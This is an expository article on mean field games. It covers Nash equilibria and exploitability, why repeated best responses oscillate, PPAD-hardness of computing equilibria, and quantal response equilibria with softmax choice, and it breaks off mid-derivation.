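# Equilibria in mean field games when agents are not perfectly rational, and how they are learned

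## Games with very many players and the Nash benchmark

A mean field game is a mathematical model of a very large population of agents, each pursuing its own reward. Every agent is affected by the population as a whole, but no single agent has a significant effect on the others. Examples include drivers choosing among roads and people deciding whether to stay at home during an epidemic. The model represents the population by its distribution over possible situations and studies one representative agent facing that distribution. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain by changing its behavior alone.

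Two groups arrived at the theory independently. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, came to it from control engineering. They looked for a "mass effect" and a set of individual strategies such that each strategy is the best reply to the mass effect and the strategies together produce it. Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, had economics and finance in mind. They took the name by analogy with statistical mechanics, where physicists replace the influence of very many particles on one another with an average field. Both groups worked in continuous time, where two coupled differential equations describe the solution. One runs backward in time and gives the value of an agent's position, and the other runs forward and gives the distribution of the population. *Learning in Mean Field Games*, a survey of algorithms by Laurière, Perrin and colleagues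 (2024), mostly uses discrete time steps and finitely many states and actions, a version that replaces the differential equations with sums and is easier to explain.

### Why N strategies become unmanageable

Take $N$ agents who play for $T$ time steps, $t = 0, 1, \dots, T-1$. At each step an agent is in some state $x$ (a place on a map, say, or "infected") and chooses an action $u$. It receives a reward $r(x, u, \mu)$ and moves to a new state $x'$ with probability $p_t(x' \mid x, u, \mu)$. The last argument is where the other agents come in. It stands for the empirical distribution, the share of agents in each state:

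$$\mu^N_t(x) = \frac{1}{N} \times (\text{number of agents in state } x \text{ at time } t).$$

All agents have the same $r$ and $p$, which depend on the other agents only through the share of them in each state. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi_t(u \mid x)$ of each action $u$ in each state $x$ at each time $t$.

In principle an agent might do better by watching everybody. Its policy would then depend on the states of all $N$ agents, and with 10 possible states and 100 agents there are $10^{100}$ combinations to plan for. Since only the share of agents in each state matters, the agent could watch the histogram instead, but 100 agents can spread over 10 states in more than four trillion ways. Each agent's best plan also depends on the plans of the other 99, so finding a Nash equilibrium means solving all 100 planning problems simultaneously. Huang and colleagues raised a related objection,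 that the standard approach requires every agent to know the states and dynamics of all the others.

An obvious simplification is to let each agent observe only its own state. This makes the policies much smaller, but Laurière and colleagues point out that it generally leads to different Nash equilibria. Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2016) also noted, in *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost*, that no general theory established the existence of equilibria when agents observe only their own state and the empirical distribution. Like the founders of mean field games, they addressed this by letting $N$ go to infinity.

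### The mean field and the representative agent

Suppose everyone uses the same policy $\pi$. With few agents the histogram is random, because each agent's moves are random. With very many agents the randomness averages out, and the histogram follows a predictable path $\mu = (\mu_0, \dots, \mu_{T-1})$. This path is the mean field. It starts from a fixed $\mu_0$ and obeys the recursion

$$\mu_{t+1}(x') = \sum_{x} \mu_t(x) \sum_{u} \pi_t(u \mid x)\, p_t(x' \mid x, u, \mu_t).$$

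This equation splits the share of agents in each state according to the actions they choose, sends each part along its transitions, and adds up what arrives at $x'$. The distribution $\mu_t$ appears twice, once as the agents who are moving and once, inside $p$, as the crowd that affects how they move.

An epidemic model from *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021) illustrates the recursion. Agents are either susceptible or infected, and 60% start infected. An infected agent recovers with probability 0.3 at each step. A susceptible agent that goes out catches the disease with probability 0.81 times the infected share, and one that keeps its distance cannot catch it. If all susceptible agents go out, the infected share after one step is $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.81 \times 0.6 \approx 0.61$. If they all keep their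 distance, it is 0.42.

Now single out one agent. It is too small to move the mean field, so from its point of view $\mu$ is a fixed timetable of how crowded each state will be. Let this agent use a policy $\hat\pi$ while everyone else uses $\pi$. Its expected total reward is

$$J(\hat\pi, \pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(x_t, u_t, \mu_t)\right], \qquad \mu \text{ produced by } \pi.$$

For fixed $\mu$ this is an ordinary single-agent decision problem, and one can solve it backward from the last step. Let $Q_t(x, u)$ be the action value, the expected total reward from taking action $u$ in state $x$ at time $t$ and acting optimally afterwards. At the end, $Q_{T-1}(x,u) = r(x,u,\mu_{T-1})$. Before that, the Bellman recursion holds:

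$$Q_t(x,u) = r(x,u,\mu_t) + \sum_{x'} p_t(x' \mid x,u,\mu_t)\, \max_{u'} Q_{t+1}(x',u').$$

An optimal policy puts probability only on actions with the highest $Q_t(x,u)$.

In the epidemic model, an agent loses 1 for each step it is infected and 0.5 for each step it keeps its distance. Distancing has no benefit at the last step, so a susceptible agent goes out. One step earlier, an agent that goes out loses 1 with probability 0.81 times the infected share, so distancing is worthwhile only if more than about 62% of the population is infected. The threshold is lower at earlier steps because an infection can last for several steps and so lead to a larger loss. Cui and Koeppl computed an approximate equilibrium for a game of 50 steps and found the pattern this reasoning suggests. Agents distance at first, then the two actions are equally good for a long stretch, and agents stop distancing as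 the end approaches.

In the limit, an agent also has no need to observe the others. The mean field is deterministic, so the agent can work it out beforehand and do just as well with a policy that depends only on time and its own state. Saldi and colleagues remark that mean field games are "not games in the strict sense" for this reason. They are single-agent control problems with a side condition on the distribution. Long before mean field games, economists studied games with infinitely many negligible players, usually by giving each player a label from a continuum such as the interval from 0 to 1. Laurière and colleagues see the main advantage of the mean field approach as avoiding the need to represent that continuum, which raises technical difficulties when each player moves at random.

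### Nash equilibrium and exploitability

The side condition is that the timetable must come true. A mean field Nash equilibrium is a policy $\pi^*$ that is a best response to the mean field it produces when everyone uses it:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi^*).$$

Eich, Fabian and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games*, write the same thing as a loop of three maps. A policy determines a mean field, through the forward recursion. The mean field determines action values, through the backward one. The action values determine a policy, by maximisation. An equilibrium is a fixed point of the loop, a policy that comes back unchanged. (The loop is slightly stricter, since it requires sensible choices even in states that no agent ever reaches.)

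The loop can be short, as in a well-known example without time steps that Laurière and colleagues retell. People choose where on a beach to put their towels, and they want to be near an ice cream stall but away from the crowd. A spot at distance $d$ from the stall with crowd density $\xi$ is worth $-d - \ln \xi$. In equilibrium every spot must be worth the same, because otherwise people would move. So $\ln \xi$ must fall by as much as $d$ rises, which means the crowd density falls exponentially with distance.

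Most policies are not equilibria, and it helps to have a measure of how far off they are. The exploitability of a policy is the most that one agent could gain by switching to a best response while all the others carry on:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \max_{\hat\pi} J(\hat\pi, \pi) - J(\pi, \pi).$$

The exploitability of $\pi$ is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium. It is measured in the same units as reward, so whether an exploitability of 0.1 is small depends on the size of the rewards in the game.

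A population can do badly even when exploitability is low. In a mean field version of the prisoner's dilemma, again from Laurière and colleagues, a cooperator receives three times the share of cooperators minus the share of defectors, and a defector receives four times the share of cooperators. Defectors always receive more than cooperators, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect and receive 0, although everyone would receive 3 if they all cooperated.

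### The left-or-right game

A very small game is enough to show most of what can happen. All agents start in the centre at $t = 0$ and choose to go left or right. They arrive at $t = 1$ and collect their reward, and the game is over. Write $m$ for the fraction that went left. Then

- left pays $b - m$,
- right pays $-(1 - m)$.

Each agent's loss is proportional to the share of agents on its own side, and $b$ is a bonus for going left. Cui and Koeppl use the game with $b = 0$ as their motivating example.

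If one side paid more than the other, every agent would choose it, and that side would be full. So whenever both sides attract someone, they must pay the same. Setting $b - m = -(1 - m)$ gives

$$m = \frac{1 + b}{2}.$$

For $b = 0$ the Nash equilibrium is $m = 0.5$, and each side has a payoff of $-0.5$. For $b = 0.5$ it is $m = 0.75$, and each side has a payoff of $-0.25$. An all-left population is not an equilibrium in either case. With $b = 0.5$ and $m = 1$, for example, agents going left get $-0.5$, while a lone agent going right would get $0$. Each equilibrium is unique because the advantage of left over right, $1 + b - 2m$, falls steadily as $m$ rises and crosses zero once.

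Exploitability is easy to compute here. Let $b = 0.5$ and let everyone toss a fair coin, so that $m = 0.5$. The reward is then 0 for going left and $-0.5$ for going right, for an average of $-0.25$. An agent who always goes left gets 0, so the exploitability of the coin toss is 0.25. Exploitability is 0.5 if everyone goes left, and zero at the equilibrium, $m = 0.75$. Even in this game, the equilibrium does not maximize the average reward, which is $-0.25$ at equilibrium but about $-0.22$ at its highest, when $m = 0.625$. At that point left still has a higher reward than right, so agents acting for themselves would switch to left.

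The equilibrium policy in this game has to randomise, sending each agent left with probability 0.75. A rule that sends all agents the same way for certain cannot be an equilibrium, but maximisation normally returns such a rule. This is one reason why repeatedly computing best responses can fail.

### What the theorems assume and what they give

Cui and Koeppl prove that a game with finitely many states, actions and time steps has an equilibrium if $r$ and $p$ are continuous in the mean field, meaning that a small shift in the crowd changes rewards and transition probabilities only slightly. They use Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which concerns maps that send each point to a set of points, and apply it to the map that sends each policy to the set of all best responses to the mean field it produces. The policies form a closed, bounded and convex set, and every policy has at least one best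 response. A mixture of two best responses is also a best response, because both use only actions of the highest value. Continuity ensures that if a sequence of policies converges, and best responses to them converge as well, then the limit of the responses is a best response to the limit of the policies. These conditions satisfy Kakutani's theorem, so some policy is a best response to the mean field it produces, which makes it an equilibrium.

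Without the continuity assumption, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose instead that in the left-or-right game, right always pays 0, while left pays 1 if at most half the agents go there and $-1$ if more than half do. If $m$ is at most a half, everyone prefers left, so $m$ would have to be 1. If $m$ is more than a half, everyone prefers right, so $m$ would have to be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the game has no equilibrium.

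The theorem does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. Cui and Koeppl mention a herd that has to settle on one of several hunting grounds, each of which may be an equilibrium. Huang and colleagues obtained uniqueness in their continuous-time model, but only under a much stronger assumption. They required the policy to react so weakly to the mean field, and the mean field so weakly to the policy, that updating the policy in response to the mean field, and then the mean field in response to the new policy, always brings two candidates closer together. Finite games typically fail this condition.

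The second theorem connects the infinite population to finite ones, which is the main reason to study the limit. Let $\pi^*$ be a mean field Nash equilibrium. Under the same continuity assumption, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a number $N'$ such that in any game with more than $N'$ agents, if all of them use $\pi^*$, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. Saldi and colleagues proved this in discrete time for very general state spaces and infinite-horizon games with discounted costs, under further technical conditions. Cui and Koeppl simplified the argument for the finite case.

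The proof is by induction on time. At $t = 0$ the agents' states are independent draws from $\mu_0$, so by the law of large numbers the histogram is close to $\mu_0$. If the histogram is close to $\mu_t$ at time $t$, then by continuity the agents move almost as in the mean field recursion, and averaging over many of them brings the histogram close to $\mu_{t+1}$. A single deviating agent directly shifts the histogram by at most $1/N$, which vanishes as $N \to \infty$. The reward from any deviation therefore approaches its reward against the fixed mean field, where by definition no deviation beats $\pi^*$.

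We can check this by hand in the left-or-right game. Suppose $b = 0.5$ and each of $N$ agents goes left with probability 0.75. An agent who counts itself as part of the crowd can then gain $1/(8N)$ by going left for certain, which is 0.0125 for ten agents and 0.000125 for a thousand.

The theorem has two limitations. First, it compares $\pi^*$ only with policies that depend on time and the agent's own state. An agent who could observe everyone else might do better in a finite population, and Huang and colleagues ruled this out only for models in which the influence of other agents takes a particularly simple form. Second, the theorem gives no value for $N'$, so by itself it does not show whether a thousand agents are enough. The converse question, whether the equilibria of $N$-player games approach mean field equilibria as $N$ grows, is generally harder, though Laurière and colleagues report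 positive answers under suitable assumptions.

### What Nash equilibrium demands of the agents

Lasry and Lions spoke of "rational players" from the start, and the equations assume a great deal of rationality. The maximum in the Bellman recursion means that agents always pick the best action, even when the second best is only slightly worse. The recursion starts at $T-1$ and works back, so agents plan to the end of the game, however long it is. The $\mu$ that enters $r$ and $p$ is the true future path of the population, so agents must predict it correctly for every step before the game begins, though they do not need to observe it. This requires them to know the rules and the starting distribution, and to expect everyone else to reason as they do.

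Even the tiny game above requires all of this. The choice at $t = 0$ brings no reward until $t = 1$, so an agent that looked only at its immediate reward would have no reason to prefer either side. An agent that looks ahead needs to know $m$, which depends on what all the others are about to do. At $m = 0.75$ both sides give the same reward, so an agent has no reason of its own to go left with probability 0.75 rather than 0.5 or 1. Yet the equilibrium requires the population as a whole to split in that proportion.

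Decision-making that falls short of these demands is usually called bounded rationality. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, whose papers of 1955 and 1979 are the first works Eich and colleagues cite for it. Eich and colleagues attribute the shortfall to people's limited capacity to process information and to psychological and social factors, and they therefore consider Nash equilibrium implausible in many realistic situations. Agents may misjudge the values of their actions, plan only a few steps ahead, forecast the population badly, or lack the computing power to work out an equilibrium. Any one of these failings is enough to change the outcome. Suppose the agents in the left-or-right game with $b = 0.5$ maximise exactly and look ahead to the end, but expect an even split. Each then expects 0 on the left and $-0.5$ on the right, so they all go left and receive $-0.5$.

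## Why repeated best responses fail and exact equilibria can be hard to compute

An obvious way to look for a mean field Nash equilibrium is fixed point iteration. It starts from a guessed mean field, computes an exact best response to it, then computes the new mean field that results when all agents play that response, and repeats these steps until the mean field stops changing. Often it never does. For some classes of games, computer scientists doubt that any fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium exists.

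### Everyone changes sides

In the left-or-right game with $b = 0$, the reward is $-m$ for going left and $-(1-m)$ for going right, and the starting guess is that 60% of agents go left.

| Round | Share going left | Left pays | Right pays | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.4 | everyone right |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | everyone left |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | everyone right |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | everyone left |

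From then on, the population switches sides every round. Each agent receives $-1$, twice the loss at equilibrium. Exploitability is 1 because an agent who moved alone to the empty side would lose nothing.

If the guess is exactly 0.5, the two sides tie and the outcome depends on how the program breaks ties. Cui and Koeppl allow it either to put all probability on the first optimal action or to divide it evenly among the optimal ones. Picking the first action sends everyone left and starts the cycle. Dividing evenly preserves the equilibrium, but only because the equilibrium is an even split. With $b = 0.5$, for example, the sides tie at $m = 0.75$, so an even division moves the population away from the equilibrium to $m = 0.5$. Everyone then goes left in the next round and right in the one after.

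Repeated best responses also fail to settle in longer games. In the epidemic game, a forecast of high infection makes susceptible agents keep their distance, which keeps infection low. If the forecast is low, distancing seems wasteful, so agents go out and infection rises. Cui and Koeppl found that exact best responses in this game had not settled after 500 rounds, and that further rounds made no qualitative difference. They also tried a game with about $2^{27}$ states, in which taxis choose between two regions of a map and get stuck where too many gather. They had to approximate the action values in this game with a neural network, and the policy again swung between two patterns.

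### Why the iteration is not a contraction

The standard proof that such an iteration converges requires a contraction. Write $\Gamma$ for the map from one mean field to the next, and $d$ for the distance between two mean fields. $\Gamma$ is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant $C$ such that

$$d(\Gamma(\mu), \Gamma(\mu')) \le C \, d(\mu, \mu') \quad \text{for all } \mu, \mu'.$$

If $C < 1$, then $\Gamma$ is a contraction, and the iteration converges to the same fixed point from every starting guess. Huang and colleagues assumed that $\Gamma$ is a contraction to prove uniqueness.

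Cui and Koeppl proved that exact best responses in finite games do not have this property, except in the trivial case where $\Gamma$ is constant. If the rule for selecting a best response can only return policies from a finite list, a non-constant $\Gamma$ is not Lipschitz continuous for any $C$. Most selection rules meet this condition. A rule that always picks the first optimal action returns a deterministic policy, and a finite game has finitely many of those. The epidemic game, with two states, two actions and 50 steps, has $2^{100}$. A rule that divides probability evenly among tied actions adds more policies, but still finitely many.

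The proof uses the jump in $\Gamma$ where the best action changes. A finite list of policies produces a finite list of mean fields, so any two different outputs of $\Gamma$ are at least some distance $\delta > 0$ apart. If we divide the straight line between two mean fields with different outputs into $n$ equal pieces, the output must change by at least $\delta$ between the ends of at least one piece. Since $n$ can be as large as we like, no constant $C$ is large enough. In the left-or-right game, $m = 0.499$ leads to everyone going left and $m = 0.501$ to everyone going right. The inputs differ by 0.002 and the outputs by 1, a ratio of 500, and the ratio grows without limit as the inputs approach 0.5.

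The exception covers games in which the best response does not depend on the crowd. In the mean field prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to every mean field, so $\Gamma$ is constant and the iteration finishes in one round.

An iteration can converge even if its map is not a contraction, as Cui and Koeppl acknowledge. If the rewards in the left-or-right game are reversed, so that left gives a reward of $m$ and right gives $1 - m$, agents want company, like the herd choosing a hunting ground. Starting from $m = 0.6$, everyone goes left and stays there, so the iteration reaches an equilibrium in one round even though the map still jumps at 0.5. Cui and Koeppl take the original game as a strong hint that the iteration fails to converge in many finite games, but the theorem does not establish this.

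The theorem also depends on there being finitely many actions. Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, describe how earlier work recovered the contraction property for continuous actions by assuming that costs curve upward strongly enough for the best action to move gradually with the population. Suppose each agent picks a number and incurs a cost equal to the square of the distance between that number and half the population's average. The best response is half the average, so every round halves the average and the iteration converges to zero. With finitely many actions, researchers instead soften the best response so that agents shift gradually between actions, or they average over past rounds.

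### Solutions that exist but may take too long to find

Complexity theory gives reason to doubt that a cleverer procedure would always find an equilibrium efficiently. An algorithm is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, and P is the class of problems with such algorithms. NP-completeness is the best-known evidence that a problem is hard, but it does not suit the problem of finding equilibria. NP is a class of yes-or-no questions, and *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes, even though finding one may be hard.

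The class that fits is PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1991. Its defining problem, End-of-the-Line, concerns a graph in which every point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the graph consists of separate paths and loops. We know one point where a path starts, and the task is to find any other point where a path starts or ends. One must exist because a path through finitely many points has to stop. But the graph can have $2^n$ points, and the input is only a short program that computes the neighbours of any given point. Following the path could take $2^n$ steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for all such graphs.

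PPAD contains every search problem that can be translated efficiently into End-of-the-Line. A problem is PPAD-complete if End-of-the-Line can also be translated efficiently into it, so a fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would give fast algorithms for everything in PPAD. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with only two players. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, lists finding market equilibria and dividing a cake without envy as other PPAD-complete problems. According to *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023), even approximating a two-player equilibrium is hard when the permitted error shrinks as any fixed power of the number of actions. These problems are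 hard only if PPAD is larger than P, which is widely believed but unproved.

### Mean field games can be as hard as ordinary games

The mean field approach replaces many planning problems with a single one, but this does not avoid the difficulty in general, although that was one hope for it. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) proves that two common kinds of mean field game are PPAD-complete, assuming only that rewards and transition probabilities are Lipschitz continuous in the mean field.

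One kind is the stationary game, which has no last step. Agents discount future rewards by a factor $\gamma < 1$ per step, and an equilibrium consists of a policy and a distribution that the policy leaves unchanged. Even with the policy fixed, finding a distribution that stays approximately the same from one step to the next is PPAD-complete. If transitions did not depend on the population, one could find it by solving linear equations. When they do, the game can encode an arithmetic circuit. Yardim and colleagues start from a circuit whose gates add, scale and compare numbers and may form loops, and build a game with one state for each gate and one base state. Agents move from the base state to a gate's state at a rate that depends on the shares of agents in the states of its input gates. In a stable distribution, each gate's share is consistent with the shares of its inputs, so one can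 read consistent values for the whole circuit from the shares. Finding such values is PPAD-complete.

The other kind is the game with a fixed length $T$, the main subject so far. It is PPAD-complete with only two time steps, even if transitions do not depend on the population at all. The proof for rewards that are linear in the mean field is short enough to sketch. Take any two-player game. Let half the population start in a state for player 1 and half in a state for player 2. In the first step each agent picks one of its player's strategies and moves to a state that records the choice. In the second step, an agent of the first group that chose strategy $i$ receives

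$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, \sigma_2(j),$$

where $A_{ij}$ is player 1's payoff when strategy $i$ meets strategy $j$, and $\sigma_2(j)$ is the fraction of the second group that chose $j$. This is the average payoff against a random member of the other group. Agents of the second group receive the corresponding payoff of player 2. Nobody in the population can gain by switching exactly when $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ form a Nash equilibrium of the two-player game. A fast algorithm for mean field games of this form would therefore solve every two-player game, which is the problem that Chen and colleagues had proved hard.

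In the result for linear rewards, the desired accuracy is part of the input, so a fast algorithm for rough answers remains possible. For rewards that also involve products, quotients, maxima and minima, Yardim and colleagues proved that it is hard to reach an exploitability of $\varepsilon$ divided by the number of states, for some fixed $\varepsilon$. In October 2026, Akbaş and colleagues still cited these results as evidence that games without further structure are hard to solve.

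### How many agents are enough

The theorem connecting mean field equilibria to games with finitely many agents does not say how many are enough. Yardim and colleagues gave explicit bounds. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the population's one-step update, the factor by which a small difference in the crowd can grow from one step to the next. If all $N$ agents use the equilibrium policy, the most that one of them can gain by deviating is at most of order

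$$\frac{T^2}{\sqrt{N}} \cdot \frac{1 - L^T}{1 - L}.$$

The $1/\sqrt{N}$ factor is the usual sampling error, as in an opinion poll. At every step, the random moves of $N$ agents add a new error of this size to the histogram, while the update multiplies the old error by up to $L$. After $t$ steps, the total error is of order $(1 + L + \dots + L^t)/\sqrt{N}$. If $L < 1$, the sum in parentheses stays bounded. If $L = 1$, it grows in proportion to $t$, and the bound on the gain becomes $T^3/\sqrt{N}$. If $L > 1$, it grows exponentially with the length of the game.

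In the epidemic game, this factor varies with the infected share. If all susceptible agents go out, an infected share of $\mu$ becomes $0.7\mu + 0.81\mu(1-\mu)$ one step later. When hardly anyone is infected, each infected agent leads to about 1.51 infected agents at the next step, so random differences between outbreaks grow by about half at each step. Over 50 steps, the factor $1.51^{50}$ is almost 900 million. But near 63%, where infection levels off if nobody distances, differences shrink by about half at each step. Because the bound uses the largest factor anywhere, it can be far too pessimistic for a population that never comes near the states where differences grow fastest.

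For some games, this bound is not too pessimistic. Yardim and colleagues constructed a game with six states in which exploitability remains proportional to the number of steps $T$ unless the number of agents $N$ is at least of order $2^T$. Rewards in this game lie between 0 and 1, so exploitability cannot grow faster than that. For a game of 50 steps, $2^{50}$ is about a million billion agents.

On even steps, agents are on the left or the right, half of them on each side at the start, and choose action A or B. Four further states record each agent's side and action. On odd steps, agents collect their rewards and are reassigned to sides, with a strong bias toward the side that had more agents. As long as the sides are exactly equal, A and B give the same reward, and in the unique equilibrium all agents choose between them with equal probability. In the infinite population, the sides stay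 equal forever. With $N$ agents, chance produces an initial imbalance of about $1/\sqrt{N}$ at least one time in ten, and the bias then enlarges it about fivefold every two steps. After on the order of $\log N$ steps, all agents are on the same side. Action A then gives a much higher reward than B, but agents who follow the equilibrium policy still choose each with equal probability. An agent that always chose A would gain in every later round. Yardim and colleagues note that a different policy would leave agents little to gain per step over a long game, so the finite game itself is not the problem.

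For stationary games, the bound on exploitability is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3}/\sqrt{N}$, but only if the population update never enlarges differences. Without that assumption, exploitability in some games falls no faster than $N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the exponent is about $-0.0145$, so going from one agent to a million reduces this lower bound by only 18%.

These bounds apply to an agent's expected gain, which could be small on average but large for agents who start in unusual positions. *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Djete and Touzi, 2026) strengthens the approximation theorem to exclude this in one-step and continuous-time games. Under a strong continuity condition, the possible gain is small for all agents, wherever they start. Under a weaker condition, it is small for all agents who start within a region that expands as the population grows.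 This difference matters when starting positions can be arbitrarily far apart, and disappears in games with finitely many states.

### Assumptions that escape the hardness

The hard games of fixed length have transitions that ignore the population, so that assumption alone does not make a game easy. It does help in combination with monotonicity, the condition of Lasry and Lions that crowding makes a state less attractive. Let $\rho_t(x,u) = \mu_t(x)\,\pi_t(u \mid x)$ be the share of agents who are in state $x$ at time $t$ and choose $u$. Rewards are monotone if, for any two policies with mean fields $\mu, \mu'$ and shares $\rho, \rho'$,

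$$\sum_{t}\sum_{x,u} \big(r(x,u,\mu_t) - r(x,u,\mu'_t)\big)\big(\rho_t(x,u) - \rho'_t(x,u)\big) \le 0.$$

The condition requires a population's rewards to be lower, on balance, where it has more agents than the other population. *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games* (2024) states that players whose policy concentrates on a state or action "will receive a small reward". *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (2025) states that in games without states, the condition reduces to payoffs that decrease as more agents choose an action. The left-or-right game is monotone because the sum is $-2(m-m')^2$, but the version in which agents want company is not, because its sum is $+2(m-m')^2$.

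*Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games* (Aydın, Başar and Saldi, 2026) shows how to compute exact equilibria under these two assumptions and Lipschitz continuous rewards. The algorithm works with the shares $\rho$ instead of policies. When transitions do not depend on the population, the possible values of $\rho$ form a convex set with flat sides. In each round the algorithm shifts $\rho$ a little toward whatever currently earns a higher reward, pulls it slightly back toward its starting point, and moves it to the nearest possible value. The pull, which weakens over time, is included because small steps alone may not converge, even in monotone games. If there are several equilibria, the algorithm converges to the one closest to the start. Each round takes polynomial time, and after $k$ rounds the remaining error in the equilibrium condition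 is at most of order $1/\sqrt{k}$. The algorithm can be slow, since a tenfold gain in accuracy may take a hundred times as many rounds. Aydın and colleagues prove that the $1/\sqrt{k}$ bound cannot be improved for this algorithm by using the left-or-right game with $b = 0$, which we can solve by hand.

The other way to avoid this difficulty is to assume contraction. In stationary games, if the population update is a contraction for every fixed policy, repeating it leads quickly to the stable distribution, which is otherwise hard to find. But computing an equilibrium also requires the agents' responses to change gradually as the population changes, and exact best responses in finite games do not. Most proofs of this kind therefore soften the responses, which, as Yardim and colleagues point out, produces a biased version of the Nash equilibrium.

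Many games of interest satisfy neither assumption. In the epidemic game, for example, transitions depend on the infected share and best responses jump. None of these guarantees therefore applies to its exact equilibrium, though this does not imply that the equilibrium is hard to compute.

### Hard to compute or hard to reach

Whether an analyst can compute a Nash equilibrium is a separate question from whether a real population ends up at one, so the difficulty of computing equilibria does not by itself show that populations do not play them.

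PPAD-completeness supports only the first claim, and only for the worst case. If PPAD is larger than P, no efficient algorithm finds an equilibrium in every game of the class. The hard cases are built from circuits and arbitrary two-player games, and a model of traffic or disease may be much easier to solve. The oscillation in the left-or-right game concerns the second claim. An analyst can solve that game in one line, but a population in which everyone best-responds to the previous round never reaches the solution.

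If a population adjusted its behavior by a rule that a computer could simulate efficiently, and that rule led quickly to equilibrium in every game, then simulating it would be an efficient algorithm for finding equilibria. So if PPAD is larger than P, no such rule exists. This applies to people as much as to programs, unless people do something that computers cannot simulate efficiently. But the argument does not show in which games a population would fail, and a population might still succeed in all the games that people actually play. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* concedes that one can debate how often the hardness matters in practice, but replies that the same doubt applies to the theorem that equilibria exist, and that anyone who considers existence relevant to economic policy should also consider the hardness relevant. That is a fair reply to economists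 who rely on existence alone, though it leaves open how real populations behave.

The oscillation is also limited evidence, because it describes behavior only if agents play the same game repeatedly, expect the last crowd to return, and all change their plans together. Such agents already fall short of Nash equilibrium, which assumes that agents forecast the crowd correctly. The size of the swings also depends on how many agents reconsider at once. If only a tenth do so in each round, the share going left ends up alternating between about 0.47 and 0.53, and exploitability falls from 1 to less than 0.03. The population never reaches the exact equilibrium, but its members could gain very little by changing their plans.

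## Agents who choose with random error

Agents who maximise exactly switch completely between two actions of nearly equal value, which can keep repeated best responses from settling. Exact maximisation also describes people poorly, since they often miss small differences in value but rarely miss large ones. In a quantal response equilibrium, agents perceive the value of each action with a random error and choose whichever action looks best, so they make large mistakes less often than small ones.

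### From psychology to game theory

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the idea that agents choose with random error to experiments in which people compared the intensity of two lights or two sounds. Their answers followed the difference in intensity, but were somewhat random when the difference was small. In 1959, Luce proposed a simple rule in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its intensity. Economists replaced intensity with expected reward.

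Luce's rule works badly for games. It requires positive rewards, and its predictions change when a constant is added to all rewards, although this gives no agent a reason to act differently. In the left-or-right game with $b = 0.5$, some rewards are negative, so we have to add a constant before applying the rule. If we add 1 to every reward, the rule predicts that 60% of agents go left, but if we add 10, it predicts about 51%. The softmax rule, which chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, avoids both problems because exponentials are always positive and a constant added to every $Q$ cancels.

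*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) brought this kind of choice into game theory. When everyone makes mistakes, each player has to allow for the others' mistakes, and this changes which actions are worth taking. The paper defines an equilibrium as a fixed point, where players respond with error to what they expect the others to do, and those expectations match how the others actually behave, errors included. This drops exact maximisation but keeps the assumption that agents forecast one another correctly.

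*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) describes two interpretations of the errors. They may be miscalculations, for example because working out the value of an action takes effort. Or they may be real influences on an agent's reward that the model leaves out, such as a driver's fondness for a particular road. Under the second interpretation, nobody makes a mistake, because each agent best-responds to rewards that only it knows in full. Under standard assumptions, the result is an ordinary equilibrium of a game with private information. Both interpretations predict the same choices in a game with one decision, but their predictions can differ when agents have to think about their own later choices.

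### How Gumbel noise produces softmax

Let the true value of action $u$ be $Q(u)$, and let the agent perceive $Q(u) + \varepsilon(u)$. The errors are independent across actions, and each follows a Gumbel distribution with scale $\alpha$:

$$\Pr(\varepsilon(u) \le z) = \exp\!\left(-e^{-z/\alpha}\right).$$

This is a bell-shaped distribution with a longer tail on the right and a standard deviation of about $1.28\alpha$. Its positive mean does not matter because it is the same for every action. To keep the formulas short, we write $a_u = e^{Q(u)/\alpha}$ and $s = e^{-z/\alpha}$.

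Suppose action $u$ looks to the agent as if it were worth $z$. Another action $u'$ looks worse if its error is below $z - Q(u')$, and the probability of this is

$$\exp\!\left(-e^{-(z - Q(u'))/\alpha}\right) = \exp(-a_{u'} s).$$

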